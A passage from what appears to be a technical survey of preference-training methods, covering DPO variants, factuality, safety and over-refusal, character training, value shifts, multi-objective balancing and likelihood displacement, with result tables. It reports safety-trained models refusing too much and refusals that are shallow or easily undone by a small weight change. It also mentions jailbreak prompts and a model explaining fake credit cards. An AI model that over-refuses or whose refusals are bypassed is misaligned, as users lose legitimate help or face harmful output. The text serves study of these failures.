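|---|---|---|
| SFT alone to the weakest of the eight losses | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| ORPO in one stage to its preference loss after separate SFT | 8.4% | 15.3% |
| Average pointwise loss to average pairwise loss | 15.3% | 20.1% |
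| Weakest pairwise loss to strongest | 19.0% | 21.5% |

Adding any preference training made the largest difference, and the choice among pairwise losses made the smallest. Tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. Adding an adjustable β raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 points for ORPO.

The starting model and the data also have large effects. In Meng and colleagues' tests, DPO training produced a score of 15.1% when it started from the open SFT version of Mistral 7B and 26.8% when it started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. The preference pairs also differed, so the starting model does not account for the whole gap. In the Olmo 3 experiments, better pairs alone raised the average score by about five points.

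These comparisons may still understate the value of a loss designed for unusual data. A test on complete pairs does not measure KTO's ability to learn from single ratings, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested only the version of APO meant for strong chosen responses. For ordinary preference pairs, a well-tuned DPO run is a good baseline. A team that wants to replace it should give the new loss the same number of tuning runs and repeat the best run of each loss with several seeds.

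## Training for a chosen behaviour

Developers can use the same training method to teach a model one behaviour, but the preference pairs have to isolate that behaviour and show where it should stop.

### From a rule to pairs

The first step is to write a rule that two people would apply in the same way. For example, "Say you are unsure when you would otherwise be guessing, and answer plainly when you know" is clear enough for labelling responses, while "Be honest about uncertainty" is too vague. The clearer rule also covers the cases where admitting uncertainty would be wrong.

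The developer then looks for prompts on which the rule changes the answer. If the rule is about uncertainty, for example, the developer would choose questions about obscure dates rather than requests for limericks.

The developer can then create the chosen and rejected responses by editing a single response, by sampling several from one model and scoring them for the behaviour, or by having a model follow the rule in one response and ignore it in the other. Editing gives the cleanest contrast because it changes only the behaviour. If the chosen responses are also longer or more polite than the rejected ones, the model may learn those traits instead.

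The last step is to add prompts where the behaviour would be a mistake and, for those prompts, mark the response without it as preferred. Without such examples, training may lead the model to overuse the behaviour, as it did in the bold-heading experiment.

### A worked example: admitting uncertainty

These three invented pairs share a subject and differ in little except the behaviour.

| Purpose | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
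|---|---|---|---|
| Admit ignorance | How many rivets did the Eiffel Tower's builders order in May 1888? | I don't know how many they ordered that month. | They ordered 214,000 rivets that month. |
| Admit only what is unknown | When did the Eiffel Tower open, and who made its first lift cables? | It opened in 1889. I don't know who made the cables. | It opened in 1889. Marchand & Fils made the cables. |
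| Guard against overuse | When did the Eiffel Tower open? | It opened in 1889. | It may have opened in 1889, but I'm not sure. |

Without the guard pair, a model could do well by hedging on everything.

Whether an answer is a guess depends on the model being trained. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured a model's confidence by sampling 20 answers to the same question. A developer could sort the prompts using this method. If 19 answers agree, the model has probably learned the fact, but if the most common answer appears only four times, that answer is probably a guess. A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently, so the developer should check the answers in the guard pairs.

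Sorting the prompts matters because training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may increase hallucinations (false claims presented as fact), as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

The test also needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't. A model that always answers "I don't know" never invents anything, so the developer should count needless hedges as well as invented answers.

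### Factual accuracy

Tian and colleagues built preference pairs for accuracy without human labels. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each response into single claims, and the team scored the response in two ways. One score was the share of its claims that a fact-checking model found to be supported by Wikipedia. The other was Llama's average confidence in the claims, measured with the 20-sample method. Two responses to the same prompt became a pair if their scores differed, so ten biographies of one person yielded up to 45 pairs.

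The results for Llama 2 7B show how the two scores differed in effect.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography | Accuracy on biographies | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia score | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| DPO, confidence score | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

DPO with either score cut errors in biographies by about 60%, but only the Wikipedia score increased the number of correct claims. Wikipedia also supplied the test's answers, which could have inflated the gain. However, human fact-checkers also found an improvement, rating Llama 1's biographies 58% accurate after SFT and 85% accurate after DPO with the Wikipedia score. GPT-4 judged Llama 1's answers less conversational after DPO than after SFT in 31 of 40 cases.

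Training on general preference data can make a model less accurate, because judges sometimes prefer a fluent, confident answer that is wrong. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini label the responses in a general dataset as factual or hallucinated. They then added pairs made by inserting false claims into correct answers, for a total of 45,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of seven models. Typical data may do less harm, because the team balanced theirs across combinations of factual labels, which probably left more pairs than usual in which the preferred answer was false.

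Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes. It swaps the responses when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. For every pair that then has a factual winner and a hallucinated loser, the loss becomes

−log σ(β × [margin − λ]), with λ = 100.

The table shows the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy.

| Training | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
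|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 7.2% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 8.0% |
| DPO with swapped labels | 28.0% | 3.6% |
| DPO with the added margin | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| F-DPO (both changes) | 8.4% | 0.8% |

A λ of 100 is very large. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 50 keeps 99% of the maximum weight, compared with 0.7% under ordinary DPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving such pairs much more weight.

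F-DPO reduced hallucinations below the starting level in all seven models except Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini produced both the labels and the test scores, so a test with fixed answers is a useful check. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with DPO.

### Accurate but unhelpful

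An answer can be accurate without being useful. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

In one study, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. For DPO, they sampled ten responses per prompt and chose the pair with the largest gap in accuracy, provided the lengths differed by no more than 10%. Without this limit, DPO tended to teach the model to write much shorter answers, since leaving out claims is an easy way to avoid errors.

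They also tried group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows averages over six tests, in which GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy of claims | Correct claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
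|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO almost matched GRPO on accuracy but had a much lower win rate. About two-thirds of the win-rate gap between DPO and the best GRPO run appeared only when the team added relevance to GRPO's reward, so most of the gap may be due to the added goal rather than the training method. A developer using DPO could require each chosen response to be at least as relevant as the rejected one.

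### Refusing without refusing too much

Judgements of helpfulness can also favour unsafe answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, used a dataset with about 27,000 training comparisons in which every response also has a safe or unsafe label. They process each pair as follows:

- if the chosen response is safe, keep the pair;
- if only the rejected response is safe, swap them;
- if both are unsafe, discard the pair.

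The rule follows from giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, which multiplies its reference probability by zero in the formula for the best policy. DPO tends to push the probability of a response that always loses towards zero, which is the goal here, although it was a weakness in the earlier discussion of unanimous preferences.

SafeDPO can also subtract a constant, Δ, from β times the margin when a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one. The ideal gap is already infinite, so Δ does not change the optimum, but it makes training separate the two responses more strongly. *BSO* (2026) calls this term a heuristic. Actual training stops at a finite gap, so the proof does not guarantee that the trained model is safe.

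Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, with "conservativeness" as a drawback. One of their examples shows how this could arise. A user feels upset and might do something bad. The replies "I can't help with that" and "I can't support harm, but I can help you cope" are both safe, so both rank above a reply that encourages the user to act. Only a comparison between the two safe replies can teach the model that the second is better.

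Guard pairs also address unnecessary refusals, by training the model to answer harmless requests that sound harmful. For "How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?", the chosen response would give the command and the rejected one would refuse. XSTest, which Kim and colleagues used, tests whether models refuse harmless requests.

DPO may also need SFT first to keep the text fluent. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) trained a small add-on for a model, using a safer model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's as the rejected ones. SFT alone improved safety only a little, and DPO alone improved safety but made the writing worse. SFT followed by DPO gave fluent, safe answers. Refusal training can also backfire, as a later section explains.

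### Training a character

A model's character is the manner in which it answers across many subjects. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona describes using gentle teasing and playful banter, as long as they remain respectful.

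A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, followed the constitution to write the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected responses. Some prompts were general, while others targeted particular statements in the constitution. Pairs are easy to produce this way, but the two responses in each pair also reflect differences in the models' ability and style. Having one model write both responses would isolate the character better.

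After DPO, each model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. The team then used these texts for SFT.

To test whether the personas persisted, Maiya and colleagues gave the models 500 new prompts with added instructions, such as to drop any role-play and answer naturally. They trained a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. On average, it identified the fully trained personas more reliably than those created by a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation), which often disappeared, or by activation steering (changing a model's hidden states as it runs).

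In another test, the original model answered first, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The earlier answer makes the trained model more likely to return to its old manner. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means perfect identification.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

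The second stage clearly helped, but the comparison does not separate the value of these texts from that of extra training.

Training also weakened traits opposed to the desired ones, although the constitutions described only what the model should be like. Maiya and colleagues conclude that training had little effect on general abilities, except with the malicious persona. But with the loving persona, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.4, far more than the standard error of 1.2, while its score on a common-sense test rose from 59.5 to 70.0.

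### Moving a model's values

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how a mixture of opinions in the training data affects a model. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed most often. For each pair of groups, they built 11 datasets, varying the share of preferred answers that came from one group from 0% to 100%.

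The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five sequences of training stages. Every sequence began with SFT, which taught the models the answer format, so the study does not show what DPO or GRPO would do alone. All stages before the last used a balanced dataset.

Liu and colleagues measured whether training amplified the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the data favours one group and 90% of the model's matching answers agree with that group, the amplification is 20 points. The table shows their results averaged over the three models and three group comparisons. A model that always agreed with the majority would score 25, and one whose answers did not depend on the mixture would score −25.

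| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

The scores for new questions are well above −25, so much of the trained preference carried over. But the new questions came from the same surveys, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

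Part of the amplification comes from counting only the model's most likely answer, so a model that gives one answer a probability of 70% is counted as choosing it every time. When the team compared full probability distributions, amplification fell, especially for SFT, but did not disappear.

DPO can also make the probabilities more extreme. If two answers start out equally likely and one wins 70% of comparisons, the ideal DPO policy at β = 0.1 makes the preferred answer about 4,800 times as likely as the other.

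GRPO learns from differences between sampled answers, so it has little to learn from if DPO has already made the model confident and most samples agree. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why amplification is weak when GRPO comes last. Amplification also largely disappeared when they trained the models to reason before answering.

### Removing a preference

Liu and colleagues then took Llama models that already favoured one party and tried to make them neutral. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset worked, however strong the initial preference was. DPO on balanced data left the preference almost unchanged.

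The formula for the DPO optimum predicts this. If two answers each win half of their comparisons, the reward gap between them is zero, and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities. If the reference model gives the two answers probabilities of 99% and 1%, the less likely answer must win about 61% of comparisons for them to become equally likely at β = 0.1.

Paths with GRPO could not restore neutrality from some starting points, whatever the mixture. Using both DPO and GRPO after SFT preserved even more of the old preference. SFT was the best method tested for changing an existing value predictably, though it also strongly amplified imbalances.

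### How deep the change goes

Models with similar preferences can differ in how easily those preferences change. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models trained in two stages. All of the models ended up favouring Democratic answers, but their preferences differed after the first stage. The table shows how often their answers flipped to the Republican side under two interventions.

| Preference after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to choose the other side's answer | Developer scales down the last stage's weight changes |
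|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models whose preference had reversed were the most resistant to the prompt, but partly undoing the last training stage often restored the old answer. Testing with prompts alone would not reveal this weakness.

Refusals may also be shallow in their reasoning. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models often reject harmful requests without working out why they are harmful, which leaves the models open to requests that disguise their intent.

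*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how DPO made GPT-2 medium less toxic. Training barely changed the parts of the network that promote toxic text. The model had learned to bypass them, and a small change to its weights restored the toxic behaviour. GPT-2 medium is much smaller than current chat models, so the same mechanism may not explain how DPO changes them.

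## Balancing several aims and adjusting them after training

Most developers want a model to have several good qualities, and these can conflict. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain quickly. Response A recommends a powerful chemical cleaner but omits the warning against mixing it with bleach. Response B suggests a plunger, then a mild cleaner. A scores 1 point higher than B on helpfulness but 2 points lower on safety.

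With a weight of h on helpfulness and 1 − h on safety, A's overall lead is h − 2(1 − h), which is positive only if h is above two-thirds. If a judge who weighs the two aims this way marks B as better, the label shows only that the judge's h was below two-thirds. A developer who later wants a different balance can't tell from the label that B was the less helpful response. A separate rating for each aim is therefore worth storing.

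### Mixing the datasets

The simplest approach is to run DPO once on a mix of helpfulness pairs and safety pairs, using the share of each kind as its weight. These shares are crude weights because mixing averages the judges' votes instead of the scores behind them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is 2 points less safe than the alternative loses 88% of safety comparisons. A response that is 10 points less safe is far more dangerous, but its loss rate only rises to nearly 100%.

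If A were 10 points less safe, a weighted score would favour it only when h was above 0.91, but a mixed dataset would favour it once helpfulness pairs made up 68% of the comparisons. Mixing therefore gives too little protection against rare but severe failures.

Training on mixed data can also improve results on one aim while worsening them on others. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B on data for helpfulness, honesty and safety together. Compared with SFT, DPO raised the safety score from 2.6 to 5.1 out of 10, but lowered helpfulness from 6.5 to 6.0 and honesty from 8.2 to 8.0.

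### Training on one aim after another

Sequential training lets a team add a new aim without starting again, but the later stage may undo the earlier one. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two aims in turn, in both orders, with four datasets. They trained only a small adapter, and each stage used the model it started from as its reference.

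The table shows implicit-reward accuracy on held-out pairs, measured against the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Order of aims | First aim, after stage 1 → stage 2 | Second aim, after stage 1 → stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, coherent | 86.1% → 80.1% | 51.2% → 59.8% |
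| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, verbose | 66.0% → 57.0% | 45.3% → 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

How much the model forgot depended on which aims it was trained on. Following instructions and being honest overlap in UltraFeedback, so training on either one improved both. In PKU-SafeRLHF, many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The model learned this strong preference almost perfectly and kept it through helpfulness training. Helpfulness was easier to lose, falling by about 10 points in both datasets when harmlessness training came second.

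Putting harmlessness first gave slightly better final scores on both aims in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The advantage was at most 2.4 points and came from single runs with 1,000 test pairs per aim, so it is only a weak reason to prefer that order.

A model can forget an earlier aim on many examples even while its average margin for that aim rises. When a model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, the share of helpfulness pairs on which it had improved fell by 10 percentage points. The average implicit-reward margin on those pairs still rose from 0.62 to 1.23, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

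Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two aims during the second stage. They were almost perpendicular, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, which suggests that the second aim did not directly conflict with the first. However, noise in gradients from small batches can by itself bring a cosine close to zero. Another possible cause is that the model stopped seeing examples of the first aim. Adding some of the earlier pairs to the second stage would be a simple precaution, though the study did not test it.

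### A weighted objective

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation) uses scores to balance the aims. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from a weighted sum of rewards. For helpfulness and safety, the best policy satisfies

β × margin = h × helpfulness gap + (1 − h) × safety gap,

where each gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on the helpfulness pairs:

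L_MODPO = −average of log σ([β × margin − (1 − h) × safety gap] / h).

The safety gap comes from a reward model trained beforehand. The loss subtracts a weighted gap for each additional aim.

In the drain example, A is the chosen response in the helpfulness data. With h = 0.5, the ideal β × margin is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. At β = 0.1, the ideal margin is −5, so training makes A less likely relative to B even though A is the chosen response. With h = 0.8, the ideal margin is 4, so training makes A more likely relative to B. These results depend on the scale of the safety scores. If the reward model's safety gaps are all too large, safety effectively gets more weight than the developer intended.

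Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment, two existing reward models provided both the labels and the true measure of success. MODPO achieved trade-offs between the two aims that were at least as good as those from RLHF with weighted rewards, and better than those from DPO on mixed data. RLHF was slightly better at harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn to refuse, which is safe.

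Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. But every setting of h requires its own model, so six settings would take about 24 GPU hours, plus the time for the reward model. Choosing the settings is also difficult because, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out, evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

A weighted sum can also miss a useful compromise. Suppose three answers have helpfulness and safety scores of (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2). No value of h ranks the last answer first, because its weighted score is always 2 and one of the other two always scores at least 2.5. A rule that maximises helpfulness among answers with a safety score of at least 2 would choose it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses such constraints and argues that methods based on a weighted score cannot recover the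 full range of trade-offs.

### Asking for a level of each attribute

A single model can cover several trade-offs if the prompt specifies which one to use. Guo and colleagues use tags in the prompt to request a level of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, such as 5 out of 5. The model first learns through SFT to produce responses whose ratings match the tags. In the DPO stage that follows, the tags also determine which response in each pair is the chosen one.

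Each response's score is a weighted sum over its attributes. The term for an attribute is its rating p or, if a level c is requested, −λ|p − c|, where the constant λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. Suppose response A is rated 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while response B is rated 3 for both. With λ = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on each attribute, the scores are as follows.

| Requested safety level | Score of A | Score of B | Chosen response |
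|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | B |
| 1 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | A |

The same two responses can therefore train the model to make opposite choices for different requests. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the tag included in the prompt.

The next table gives scores out of 10 for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. The safety test used jailbreak prompts.

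| Training and tag | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| DPO on mixed data | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Tagged model, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Tagged model, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Tagged model, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The tags work, but they don't remove the trade-off. Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 when using the best tag for each test, but no single tag averaged more than 6.71. Asking only for harmlessness greatly reduced helpfulness. To get the higher average in practice, a developer would need to identify the type of each request and set the tag accordingly.

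Combining tags can make responses safer. When the team asked for high helpfulness and honesty, the model listed ways to hide money from the police. When they also asked for harmlessness, it discouraged this and suggested legal ways to protect savings instead. The developer should set the harmlessness tag, since a user could otherwise turn it down.

*One Model for All* (2026) has a similar goal and uses RLHF to train one model that responds to different preferences. It calls this controllability, to distinguish it from alignment to a single fixed preference.

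### Averaging the weights

Another approach is to train one model for each aim, starting from the same checkpoint, and average their weights. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed this for models trained on different rewards. With θ_help and θ_safe for the two sets of weights, the blend is

θ = h × θ_help + (1 − h) × θ_safe.

Two training runs provide a continuous range of blends, and each blend costs no more to run than a single model.

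However, averaging two models' weights does not average their behaviour, because a network multiplies many of its weights together. If an output were the product of two weights, models with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) would both output 3, but the model with their average weights, (2, 2), would output 4. The averaged model therefore needs its own tests. In the controlled experiment by Zhou and colleagues, averaging the weights of two DPO models gave worse trade-offs than MODPO.

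*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) compares merging with data mixing and sequential DPO, and tests refusals as well as safety.

### Blending probabilities at decoding time

Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) changes the strength of preference training after it has finished. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed that if a trained policy is the exact optimum for some β, the optimum for β/λ is proportional to

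π_ref^(1−λ) × π_trained^λ.

This follows from the formula for the best policy, in which the ratio of the trained probability to the reference probability is proportional to e^(r/β). Raising that ratio to the power λ gives e^(λr/β), which is the factor for a regularisation strength of β/λ.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference probabilities were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the optimum at β = 1 was 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. An equal geometric blend (λ = 0.5) multiplies the two probabilities for each response, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, which is exactly the optimum at β = 2. An ordinary average would give 0.34, 0.30 and 0.36.

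Computing the exact blend requires a sum over all complete responses, so DeRa works one token at a time, taking a weighted average of the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities). The result is approximate because DeRa chooses each token without accounting for how much the models disagree about later tokens.

Suppose a reply begins with "Yes" or "No", and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. They agree on what follows "No". After "Yes", two continuations are possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each complete "Yes" reply has a blended weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, so the two total 0.3, while "No" has a weight of 0.5. The exact blend therefore starts with "Yes" 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the time, but the token-by-token version does so 50% of the time.

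The approximation was still useful. On summaries of Reddit posts, models blended by DeRa had win rates close to those of models retrained at the corresponding β. For λ above 1, where DeRa extrapolates beyond the trained model, win rates still agreed well, but the models' accuracy at ranking response pairs diverged. With Zephyr, a λ of 10 made a refusal partly incoherent, while at a λ of 0 the model explained how to make a fake credit card, as the reference model did. A developer who lets users adjust λ should therefore set a lower and an upper limit.

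DeRa runs both models for every token, which doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising β, then training one model at that value. For Zephyr, results with DeRa suggested that halving the alignment strength would reduce performance only slightly. A model retrained at β = 0.2 scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original at 0.1, and kept more of its mathematical ability.

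The same method can combine several aims. If one model is optimal for helpfulness and another for safety, both at the same β, the optimal policy for a reward that weights helpfulness by h and safety by 1−h is proportional to π_help^h × π_safe^(1−h). MODPO trains a model to approximate this policy. Combining the two models' outputs instead allows h to change for each request, but every response requires running both models.

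### When the prompt stops working

The easiest way to adjust a model's behaviour is to ask for the change in the prompt, but preference training can make such requests less effective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini to favour one side of everyday value questions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, with a separate training run for each end of each dimension.

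Each DPO run made three passes over 438 pairs, and the preferred answer always came from the side being trained. The researchers repeated all 12 runs at four values of β (2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05). The paper reports the inverse of these values, so its β of 20 corresponds to 0.05 here, the weakest constraint. They then asked the models new questions, either neutrally or with an instruction to answer from a particular side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides.

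When the question was neutral, the model chose the trained side almost every time at every β. Steerability depended much more on β. It stayed above 80% at β = 2 but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, and it fell faster as β decreased. Weakening the constraint by lowering β therefore added little to the default and removed most of the user's control. A team that wants a strong default should look for the largest β that produces it, and separately test whether the model follows opposing instructions.

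The model had also become worse at recognising which answer matched the requested side, which suggests that the problem was more than a refusal to comply. In a related experiment, SFT left Llama 3.1 with a steerability of 0.9%. Training it to identify the answer that matched each side raised this to 95%, while the model still chose its trained default on 90% of questions. The similar wording of the recognition questions and the steering instructions may have helped. The researchers did not test this training after DPO.

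These figures probably overstate the loss in ordinary use, because the training data was entirely one-sided and the tests were multiple-choice. At one late checkpoint, the Llama models were steerable on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. But their free-text answers still leaned towards the untrained side on average when the prompt asked for it, scoring 4.9 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with that side.

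Training on varied requests may prevent some of this damage. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made a model less responsive to attribute tags, while DPO on pairs whose preferred response depended on the tag preserved its responsiveness. A developer could apply the same idea to plain-language instructions by including pairs in which the prompt asks for a different approach and the chosen response takes it.

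### Comparing the methods

| Method | Training cost | Cost per response | Adjustment after training | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | One run per balance | One model | None built in | Can undervalue severe failures |
| Sequential DPO | One stage per aim | One model | None built in | Depends on the aims and their order |
| MODPO | Reward models, then one run per balance | One model | Choice among trained models | Good in small tests; depends on reward scales |
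| Attribute tags | SFT and DPO on rated responses | One model | A few levels, set per request | Clear effects, but one tag can harm other aims |
| Weight averaging | One run per aim | One model | Any blend, but each needs its own weights | Each blend needs testing |
| DeRa, one aim | One run | Two models | Continuous, set per request | Good between the two models, weaker beyond them |
| DeRa, several aims | One run per aim | One model per aim, sometimes plus the reference | Continuous, set per request | Exact in theory, approximate token by token |
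| Prompting | None | One model | Any instruction, set per request | Can weaken after one-sided training |

For a product with one fixed balance, mixed data is a sensible baseline, and MODPO is worth the extra work when the severity of failures matters. If the balance must change with each request, attribute tags take much less compute to run at scale than DeRa, but they need rated data and offer only the levels the model has learned. DeRa is more attractive when a team already has both models and wants to try many strengths before doing another training run.

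## When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. In the first worked pair, the log-probabilities started at −120 for the chosen response and −110 for the rejected one. Suppose training lowers both to −125. The log-ratios are −5 and −15, so at β = 0.1 the loss is 0.313, the same as when both ended at −118. But the chosen response is about 148 times less likely than before training.

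In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss is also falling. Displacement often starts late. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of the chosen response rises slowly at first and then declines, while that of the rejected response falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that handle images, with a marked decline after step 1,000.

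The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must gain the probability those two lose. Any one long response loses only a tiny amount, since a log-probability of −120 is a probability of about 10⁻⁵². The loss matters because an update that makes one refusal less likely tends to make similar refusals less likely too, and together they may account for most of the probability.

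Displacement is harmful when probability moves from the chosen response to worse ones, but not when it moves to equally good ones, such as paraphrases. In maths, where few answers are correct, almost any displacement is harmful.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in a very simple setting. Each prompt asked whether a model would say a certain statement, and each answer was a single token. After a short round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers for 100 updates, then repeated this with other prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over runs.

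| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
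| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Maybe", other spellings of "sure" |

Some of these drops are trivial, because the model only shifted probability from "Yes" to "yes" with a space in front. Harmful drops occurred when the preferred and rejected responses meant nearly the same thing. For example, five updates training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" raised its probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average.

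The harm was usually brief or rare. By update 25, the tokens that had gained most in OLMo were spellings of "no". In Gemma, no more than three of ten runs had "yes" or "Yeah" among the three biggest gains after five updates. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage. The experiment still shows that none of these is necessary, because displacement occurred with one prompt and one token, in a model with 8 billion parameters, and in models that had skipped SFT.

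### Why an opposite answer can gain

The model computes a hidden state h from the text so far. Each token z has an unembedding vector W_z, and its logit is the dot product of h and W_z. DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, which also raises the logits of other tokens whose unembeddings point that way.

In an invented example, each token has two numbers: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The first number measures how negative the word is, so the direction from "Never" to "No", (−0.5, −1), points away from negativity. Adding this direction to h changes the logits as follows:

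| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Never | −1.75 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
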